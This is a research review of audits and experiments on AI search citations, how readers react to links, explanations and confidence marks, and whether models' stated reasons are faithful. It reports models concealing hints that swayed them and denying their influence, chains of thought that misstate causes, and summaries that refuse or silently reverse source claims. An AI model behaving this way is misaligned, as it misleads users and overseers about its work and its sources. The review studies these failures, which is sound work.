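The most detailed recent audits of citation support concern Google's AI Overviews. Oumi tested the overviews for the *New York Times* with 4,326 difficult factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used 3,611 health questions, many long and detailed.

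| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of searches | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Difficult trivia | Trending searches | Health |
| Text checked | Linked passages | Cited pages | Cited pages |
| Statements supported | 67% | 89% | 57% |

The figures differ partly because the auditors checked different things. Oumi compared each statement only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a statement could fail even if another part of the page supported it. Xu and colleagues used the text of the whole page. They found that 11% of all claims failed, with 4.1% conflicting with the page and 7.0% missing from the text they could retrieve. Some of the missing claims may therefore have been in parts of the page that their software couldn't read.

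The 57% for health is an estimate for statements with a citation, and Agnoli and colleagues already corrected it for their software's strictness. When they checked 100 of the software's classifications by hand, they disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that the software had missed. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. If these count as unsupported, as they would in a measure of recall, the links supported about 40% of the factual statements that could be checked. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake that was not in any of the cited pages.

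Oumi and Agnoli et al. both used versions of Oumi's checking software, so their results aren't fully independent. The 89% figure is probably the best guide to everyday searches, and the 57% figure to long questions where the details matter. Neither is a good estimate for politics, because Google shows overviews less often on politically sensitive topics.

Google told the *New York Times* that Oumi's study "has serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's corrected version of SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. Errors in the benchmark could affect how often Oumi judged an overview to be correct, but could hardly affect how often it found that a linked passage supported a statement. Google's point about what people search for is stronger,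 and the higher figure from trending searches suggests that it is right. Google also notes that it advises people, in small print under each overview, to double-check the answer, but this advice is of limited use when the linked pages don't contain the claim.

The most informative audit of chatbots is by Suzgun and colleagues, who tested six of them over two weeks in February 2026. The team wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answered more than 90% correctly, and GPT-5 answered 85% correctly. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower when the questions came without answer options.

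More than 70% of the errors happened because a chatbot found nothing useful or found a related page with different details. When it had the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, partly because they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Small mistakes in the question were a bigger problem. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to questions about American and Canadian news, the accuracy of the four models they tested fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The chatbots often accepted the false detail and looked for information that fitted it. So a resident who misremembers the proposed charge could get an answer that repeats the mistake and includes links.

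### What has improved and what hasn't

Oumi twice tested Google's AI overviews on factual questions. The share with the correct answer rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

Answers without any links have also become rarer. The BBC ran a study before the EBU's, using answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the number of answers without a direct link in the BBC's sample fell from 25 to one, and the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The improvement is probably real but may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hardest for assistants. By February 2026, the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of answers, although the researchers had told them to cite their sources.

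The links haven't improved as much as the answers, and on Google they may support the answers less well than before. In Oumi's test, 37% of the correct overviews in October 2025 contained something that the linked passages didn't fully support. In February 2026, the figure was 56%. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%, even though accuracy rose.

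Readers can't judge the quality of an answer by its links without opening them. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. Xu and colleagues found that overviews citing credible sites were hardly more faithful to their sources than other overviews. Among the chatbots, Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often but was the third most accurate. Links can also be missing where people most need them. In the health audit, 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

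It is less clear whether chatbots' links support their news answers better than they used to. Suzgun and colleagues recorded which sites the chatbots cited, but did not check whether each page supported the sentence beside it. The EBU study did check this, but it tested products from mid-2025.

A newer problem is that the cited page may itself be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that all four cited AI-generated pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), which apparently describes the same audit, reports that a detector flagged about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated, though it may have misjudged some. The assistant's 15% could link to a local news article that another chatbot had written from the transport department's forecast. That link would count as full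 support, but it would provide no evidence beyond the forecast itself.

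## Which aids help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

A link, an explanation or a confidence mark is useful if it leads people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In the most informative experiment so far, links to accurate pages helped people do this to some extent, while explanations led them to accept both right and wrong answers. Links in real AI answers are less reliable than the ones in that experiment, and most people don't open them.

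### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system. Theta was wrong half the time, but the participants didn't know that. Some answers were a single sentence. Others added a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, or both. The researchers took the paragraphs from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. All the links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate.

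Kim and colleagues call the paragraph of detail an explanation, although it is strictly a justification.

| People who answered correctly | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong. Even with sources alone, more than two thirds of people agreed with a wrong answer.

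The figures for wrong answers are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. People were still fairly sure of their answers. When Theta was wrong and gave both an explanation and sources, their average confidence rating was 5.6 out of 7, although fewer than one in four had the right answer.

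### The best aid depends on the error rate

Theta was wrong far more often than most current chatbots. The figures for right and wrong answers can be combined to estimate how people would do with a better system. If *p* is the share of the system's answers that are right, then

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when it is wrong).

With sources alone and a system that is right 70% of the time, this gives 0.7 × 73.4% + 0.3 × 31.8%, or 60.9%. The last column below shows the result for an imaginary reader who accepts every answer.

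| Share of AI answers that are right | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.4% | 35.5% | 44.3% | 40.1% | 30% |
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 53.6% | 59.9% | 60.9% | 62.9% | 70% |
| 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 90% |

Adding an explanation to the sources raises readers' accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when the AI is wrong. These effects balance when the AI is right about 57% of the time. Below that rate, sources alone are best, and above it, sources with an explanation are best. An explanation without sources is never the best choice.

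The last column shows that with a system that is right 90% of the time, a reader who believed everything would do better than any of the four groups, because people in the experiment rejected at least a fifth of Theta's right answers. The calculation assumes that people would treat each answer the same way whatever the system's record, but they would probably trust a system more after seeing it get things right.

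Overall accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, though some mistakes often do more harm than others. Suppose a system that is right 90% of the time gives 1,000 answers. Readers who see only sources would reject about 9 more wrong answers than readers who also see an explanation, but they would also reject about 59 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if believing a wrong answer does at least roughly seven times as much harm as doubting a right one. This might well be true for the date of a vote, because a resident who doubts the correct date can look it up, while one who believes a wrong date may miss the vote.

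### Links that few people open

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened links in 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people checked even less often. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and gave them answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Hovering showed the page's web address, so even these participants may not have read any of the page.

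People describe themselves as more careful than the click records suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. About 95% said they verify answers some of the time, most often by looking for more information online. Only 14 people said they always do. The survey and the click records are compatible, since someone who checks only one answer in ten still belongs to the 95%.

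Links therefore mostly affect people who never open them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Some citations were random, taken from answers to other participants' questions. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results are weaker. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and when they checked the random citations, they trusted the answer no more than if it had cited nothing (7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations).

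*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) is the largest test of links on political subjects. In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, five of them about policy debates such as gun control, immigration and taxes on the wealthy. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Of the five policy debates, only civilian oversight of the police showed a statistically significant rise in trust.

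In some answers, Li and Aral replaced a valid link with a broken or irrelevant one. This had no detectable effect on trust, and they conclude that even invented links create trust. But they replaced only one link per answer, so the experiment mainly shows that people overlook a single bad link. Participants in the Ding experiment who saw only random citations were harder to fool.

One of Google's answers was wrong before Li and Aral changed anything. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for falling prices, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly raised people's trust in this answer too.

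People may be least careful when they ask AI about politics. Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers to their political questions more than answers to other questions. After reading the questions, the researchers suspect that people often worded them to fit what they already believed. If so, a resident who asks "why won't the congestion charge work?" may get an answer that feels right and see no reason to check it.

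### Why detail persuades

Detail is a fairly good sign that a person knows a subject. Someone who can explain how the city made its traffic forecast, and with which data, has probably studied it. A language model can supply such detail as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, so detail doesn't indicate that its answer is right, but readers still respond to it. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found explanations convincing even when the explanations had little content. People also judge explanations more by surface features such as fluency when they are short of time or know little about the subject.

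Explanations also seem to satisfy curiosity. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation or sources, 71% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. For wrong answers, where asking more might have helped, the share fell almost as much, from 65% to 28%.

In the Kim experiment, people spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a link. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the experiment's figures imply that people who open a link are about 7.5 percentage points more likely to end up with the right answer. Even if clicking caused the whole difference, that is nearly 14 minutes of checking for each additional right answer. Many people would sensibly decline to spend that time on an idle question. Checking seems more worthwhile on the evening before a vote, but a resident still has to know which of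 the assistant's many claims to check.

Asking a chatbot to say more may not help readers much. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT and then try again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. People kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study was small, but it suggests that follow-up prompts can make people more confident without making their answers more accurate.

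A general account of how the system works didn't help either. Li and Aral showed one group a description of AI Overviews, adapted from Google's own, that covered the tool's advantages and weaknesses. It had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. They had read that Google's methods "significantly mitigate" invented statements, which may be true in general, but they had learned nothing about whether the answer they were shown was sound.

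### Explanations written to mislead

Theta's bad explanations supported wrong answers to trivia questions. A campaign could use a language model to write equally fluent reasons for believing a false news story. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such reasons in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, using text from GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the 1,192 American participants rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia statements. Each person rated 20 items from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it.

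A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected than others against misleading reasons. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a misleading reason for it. But people believed false headlines less when the reason didn't logically support the verdict, so some readers were evaluating the argument and not just its tone.

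The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, has weaker support. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and they measured it by how far people's ratings moved. Someone who already thinks a true headline is true has little room to move after an honest explanation, but a lot of room after a misleading one. The paper also includes an example that treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, even though flight recorders are bright orange. That item was trivia, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

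The size of the effect today is uncertain. Current models write much better than GPT-3, which could make their misleading reasons more persuasive. But the experiment presented the AI as a tool for judging whether statements were true, which would have more authority than a campaign leaflet.

### Confidence marks

A confidence mark shows how certain the system is, or how well other sources agree with it. A good mark would be calibrated, meaning that answers marked "85%" are right about 85% of the time. Readers could then check the answers with low marks and accept the rest. In the two largest experiments, the researchers chose the marks themselves to see how people would react, so neither experiment tested calibrated marks.

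Li and Aral highlighted statements in green if they had a valid reference and in orange if other pages contradicted them. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Li and Aral conclude that marking confidence makes people trust AI less "whether that confidence is high or low", but no participant saw an answer with only green. Trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange than with both colours, so the orange-only answers must account for most of the loss. Some of that loss may have been justified, since orange marked claims that other pages contradicted.

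Highlighting also led people to spend about five seconds less on each answer, perhaps because they treated the colours as a substitute for reading. Li and Aral told another group what percentage of users had found each answer helpful, but picked the numbers at random. Low percentages still reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of adding links.

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one AI answer and varied the marks beneath it. The answer concerned a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and half the versions were wrong. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing by it, and the wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. The marks expressed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer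 was right.

| Average rating of the answer's accuracy (1 to 5) | |
|---|---|
| High-confidence mark | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence mark | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

A confidence mark that carried no information affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, though both effects were small. Percentages produced less trust than plain "high" or "low" labels. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer affected their trust, and correctness mattered far more than anything else. But people lost more trust overall if they had seen a high-confidence mark, which gives companies some reason not to overstate confidence.

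These screenshots weren't about politics, and participants only rated them. People might pay more attention to the marks if they had to act on an answer, so the experiment may understate the marks' effect in ordinary use.

In interviews with eight young users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Confidence scores are supposed to guide readers' checking, but one participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

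The problem is worse for political answers, which often combine several kinds of claim. If the assistant marked its answer about the congestion charge "85% confident", the number could be the probability that traffic would fall, that it would fall by about 15%, or only that the transport department's page contains that figure. These probabilities are very different. Marking a single statement and briefly explaining what the number refers to would be clearer than marking the whole answer.

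### Showing the passage

Showing the relevant passage beside the claim is the most promising way to make checking easier. For the 15% figure, a resident could read the transport department's own sentence, perhaps "we forecast that 15% fewer vehicles will enter the zone". The sentence takes seconds to read and shows what the figure measures and that it is only a forecast. Several people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* asked for such quotations.

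Greta Warren also led *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a percentage showing how certain the AI was, and two evidence documents that participants could open without leaving the page. They had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants overwhelmingly called the evidence the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less when the AI also gave a written explanation, which fits what Kim and colleagues found with links.

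In the researchers' early trials, people could take as long as they liked to say whether each claim was true. They often concentrated on reading the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to get them to consider it at all. When evidence is easy to reach and there is enough time, at least some people would rather judge the evidence for themselves.

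Everyone in the main experiment could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people do with passages than with links. Calling something useful also doesn't prove that it led to the right decision. A passage can also mislead by what it leaves out, for example if another page of the same document predicts more traffic on the ring road.

Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) emphasised replicability, meaning that someone else should be able to repeat a fact-check and reach the same verdict. For that, an assistant would have to show what it searched for as well as what it found. The fact-checkers also wanted AI tools to explain why they were uncertain. A statement such as "the two forecasts we found disagree about the ring road" gives the reason and tells a resident what to look up, whereas a bare percentage doesn't explain the uncertainty.

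### Flagging contradictions

Explanations for wrong answers sometimes contain contradictions. In the Kim experiment, one of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction like this, and none of its right ones did. People answered correctly 30% of the time after a contradictory explanation, compared with 17% after a consistent wrong one.

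Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. In an answer about the congestion charge, it might catch a claim that traffic will fall by 15%, "from 40,000 vehicles a day to 38,000", which is only a 5% fall. Such a warning would take the reader almost no effort to use and would point to a specific problem.

The evidence for highlighting contradictions is thin, however. Nobody tested it, and the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. About 70% of people agreed with Theta despite the contradiction, though highlighting it might have lowered that share. Nine of the 12 wrong explanations were consistent, so a contradiction detector would have missed them. If companies train models to contradict themselves less often without making them more accurate, readers will lose one of the few clues they can spot without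 outside knowledge.

### Giving both sides

An assistant can also argue both for and against a claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes experiments in which 80 people checked claims with a language model, a search engine or both. People who read the model's explanations worked faster than those who used the search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance but didn't make them significantly more accurate than a search engine did. Combining search results with the model's explanations was no better than search results alone.

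Each group was small, and the models dated from 2023. The approach also suits some questions better than others. A fluent argument for the wrong date can only harm a resident who asks when the vote is, but a good answer to whether they should support the charge would consist mostly of the case for and against it. Even then, giving each side the same space can make a weak argument look as strong as a good one, so the assistant should also show what evidence each side has.

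Tim Miller, who surveyed the research on explanation, has proposed going further and leaving out the recommendation. The system would give evidence for and against each possibility, and people would reach their own conclusions. This is appealing for political choices, but it would require far more reading than a one-line "yes", and the system would still select which evidence to include.

### Asking readers to judge first

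Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make people think before they see the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own prediction first. A resident who guessed that traffic would fall by 5% can compare that with the AI's prediction of 15% and may wonder why the two differ.

Making a first guess isn't enough protection. In the headline experiment, everyone rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, and misleading reasons still changed their minds. Danry and colleagues didn't include a comparison group that saw the verdict straight away, and such a group might have done even worse. A first guess also doesn't help readers decide who is right, and people with firm political views could use theirs as a reason to reject a sound answer.

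The method would be easier to use in a newspaper than in a chatbot. A newspaper could ask readers to guess how much traffic fell in another city after it introduced a charge, then show the measured figure and its source. Someone who has just typed a question into a chatbot wants an answer, and would probably skip a request to guess it first.

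## Do a model's stated reasons show why it gave its answer?

The explanations that persuaded readers in those experiments were justifications. Chatbots also offer what look like causal explanations, either in reasoning written before an answer or when a user asks why they gave it. Tests suggest these explanations contain some information about what produced the answer. But they often leave out something that changed the answer, and readers can't tell from the text when that has happened.

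### How a model writes its reasons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into lists of numbers. It runs these through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of values fixed during training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. If a resident asks whether the congestion charge would cut traffic, "Yes" might get 70% and "Possibly" 20%. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

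Many models write out steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and some chatbots show users all of it or a summary. Writing the steps helps with harder problems, because each new token can draw on what the model has already written. But most of the calculation behind each token never appears as text. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, point out that a correct answer doesn't show that the model relied on the steps it wrote. In their tests on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, the faithfulness of the reasoning was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

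When the resident asks "why did you say that?", the software adds the question to the conversation and the model generates a reply the same way it generated its answer, one token at a time. The model has no record of its earlier calculation. For this reason, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, in their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), think it unlikely that such replies reflect genuine introspection. They add that asking a model for reasons can change its answer.

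When a model is asked why it gave an answer, its reply may be more than guesswork. The same model is processing the same conversation, so some of what shaped the answer may also shape the explanation. Experiments are needed to determine how much.

### Planting a hint

The simplest experiment changes one thing in the question. Suppose the assistant says the charge would cut traffic, but says it wouldn't when the resident adds "I own a shop in the centre and I'm sure this will fail". If this happens consistently over many runs, the added sentence caused the change. If the stated reasons cover only traffic counts, they are unfaithful, because they omit that cause.

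In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasons include what influenced their answers. They added features to the prompts, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was correct. These features changed the models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, and again found that the reasoning sometimes left out hints the models had used.

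In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions containing a hint that always pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B". Without special instructions, they mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A warning that researchers were monitoring the reasoning made no significant difference.

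The 20.7% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. A model that answers correctly leaves out nothing important by not mentioning a false hint. The more worrying cases are those in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. This happened in 382 (10%) of the 3,819 trials in which nobody had told the model to look for hints. These cases must make up at least 32% of the answers that matched the hint in those trials, based on Mehta's totals.

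Some of the 382 are probably coincidences. Over the whole experiment, models chose one of the two unhinted wrong options 1,075 times, so they would sometimes have chosen the hinted option anyway. Mehta didn't run each question with and without its hint, which would have separated coincidences from answers changed by the hint. All these rates are also rough because software identified mentions by searching for words such as "notice" and "believes", and no person checked the results.

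After each answer, Mehta asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In about 99% of trials, the model said it had noticed hints. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them, but the question is leading. When Mehta told models in advance to look for hints, they reported hints in 68% of questions that contained none. This instruction also lowered their accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and made them follow hints more often.

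The replies about influence may be more revealing. Mehta recorded a denial in 317 of the 382 cases. Almost every model admitted noticing the hint, so most of these denials were presumably about its influence. Some may have been true, given the coincidences, but a resident who asks a chatbot outright whether their wording swayed it shouldn't rely much on a "no".

Hints about a user's opinion were among the most troubling. In a smaller experiment, models followed them 45.5% of the time and mentioned them 43.6% of the time. They followed hints that cited a textbook almost as often (40.9%) but mentioned those far more often (71.8%). People tend to word political questions to fit what they already think, so their own opinion may be part of the reason for the answer, and the chatbot is unlikely to list it.

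### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests record only failures, and they stop working once hints no longer sway models' answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes testing whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case, a property researchers call simulatability. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should make those predictions more accurate.

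In their experiment, a model received a short description of a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. The researchers then picked a second real case that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Another AI model predicted the first model's answer to the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The researchers compared both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

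The improvement depends on how much room there was to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the errors that remained without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 80 with them. The normalised gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or one third, because the explanations removed 10 of the 30 errors. A rise from 90 to 100 is also ten points, but the gain is 1 because no errors are left. A negative gain would mean the explanations misled the predictor on average.

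The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the 18 models tested, which came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Every model's explanations helped on average, but even the best left nearly two thirds of the errors. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only some of the remaining errors. For two models with measured gains of about 35%, the researchers estimated that the highest gains any predictor could reach were 78% and 91%.

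An explanation could help a predictor just by giving a sensible reason for the answer, even if it contains no self-knowledge. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
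| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which contradicts the position of Herrewijnen and colleagues. But the table also shows that another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the gain. The predictors learned mostly how a competent model would argue for that answer, and only a little that was specific to the model that gave it.

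The averages also don't show that in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid intervening because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The four men died both times, so its choices can't have been based on the principle it stated. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

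Explanations were least informative for moral dilemmas of this kind, with an average gain of 6.0%, and most informative for diagnosing diabetes, at 42.8%. Political questions often resemble the dilemmas more than the diagnoses because they involve choosing between people's interests. Nobody has run this test on open-ended political answers. All the predictors were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human reader would learn.

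Readers can still test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the assistant says the charge would work because the city has good buses, a resident can ask about a similar city with poor ones. If the answer is the same, good buses probably weren't the deciding reason.

### Reading reasons as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind can settle how faithful an explanation is. Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's answer, so a changed answer may reflect the punctuation rather than the feature the experimenter meant to test. Identical questions can also get different answers and explanations from one run to the next. These are good reasons to use natural examples and many runs, as Mayne and colleagues partly did, but not to give up on testing. Random noise could hardly explain why models mention hints from textbooks so much more often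 than hints from users.

The position paper recommends treating a model's stated reasons as justifications that people can evaluate, not as reports of how it reached its answer. This works well for claims that a resident can look up, such as a fall in another city's traffic, but it doesn't work for complaints about bias, because even a sound argument can't show what led the model to its answer.

Stated reasons are also hard to evaluate, because a clear chain of thought can lead to a wrong answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took one model's reasoning on medical calculations, removed any statement of the final answer and gave the rest to other models. Those models agreed with each other up to 66% of the time, compared with 25% without the reasoning, but the answer they agreed on was often wrong.

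The researchers also asked 15 people who worked in computer science or healthcare to rate some of these texts for clarity, ease of following and how confident they felt that they understood them. The ratings correlated more closely with how strongly a text brought models into agreement than with how accurate the models' answers were. This is weak evidence, with so few people and only four kinds of text, but it fits the experiments in which fluent explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong answers, even though these raters were specialists.

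### When a summary departs from its source

Readers of an AI news summary usually want to know what someone said or found. If a model considers the source false or offensive, it may alter the content without telling them. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how often this happens. (They call it unfaithfulness to a source, which is different from an explanation that misreports its causes.)

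One experiment used 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made a claim that conflicts with it. Models then summarized each document. Because only the claim changed, any difference in how well the models reported the two versions came from the claim.

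Another AI model sorted the summaries into eight types. The examples below use an imaginary study whose stated conclusion is that a congestion charge made a city's air dirtier.

| What the model does | What a reader would see | Counted as acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the claim | "The study found that the charge made the air dirtier." | Yes |
| Adds a separate disclaimer | The same sentence, then a note that other research disagrees | Yes |
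| Hedges | "The study claims that the charge made the air dirtier." | No |
| Inserts a judgement | "The study falsely concludes that ..." | No |
| Summarises part, then corrects | "The study looked at air quality. However, charges reduce pollution." | No |
| Recasts the source | "This satirical study ..." | No |
| Refuses | No summary | No |
| Silently reverses the claim | "The study found that the charge made the air cleaner." | No |

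The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of five open-weight families: Llama-3.1, Tulu-3, OLMo-3, Gemma-3 and Aya Expanse. Every model did worse on the conflicting claims, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting 99% of the agreeable claims acceptably but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Larger models tended to do worse. In the Llama-3.1 family, the gap grew from 7.2 points for the small version to 26.1 for the large one.

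Some departures were much easier for a reader to notice than others. On health misinformation, false science and social bias, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time, while a large version of Tulu-3 silently reversed it 46.9% of the time. The researchers trace much of the problem to preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. Before that stage, the same Tulu model reversed the claim only 6.2% of the time. When they rebuilt a smaller model's training pairs so that accurate summaries of disagreeable sources counted as the better answers, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

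Written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the models' changes to a source's claims. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning was mostly about structure and style, and never about whether the claim was true. Claude's reasoning usually included an argument that the source was misinformation, so a reader would at least be warned. Asking for reasoning first also made some models much worse at reporting the claims. Claude then reported only 10.3% of the conflicting claims acceptably, and it often failed because it treated the source as parody or a thought experiment.

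The results for political news are less alarming than the headline figures. On historical, political and other subjects where the models had no firm answer, every model reported at least 86.6% of the sources acceptably when asked only for a summary. The study also counts hedging as a failure, but a good reporter would routinely write "claims" about an unproven assertion. When Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, hedging was the main departure from the posts, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim without saying so.

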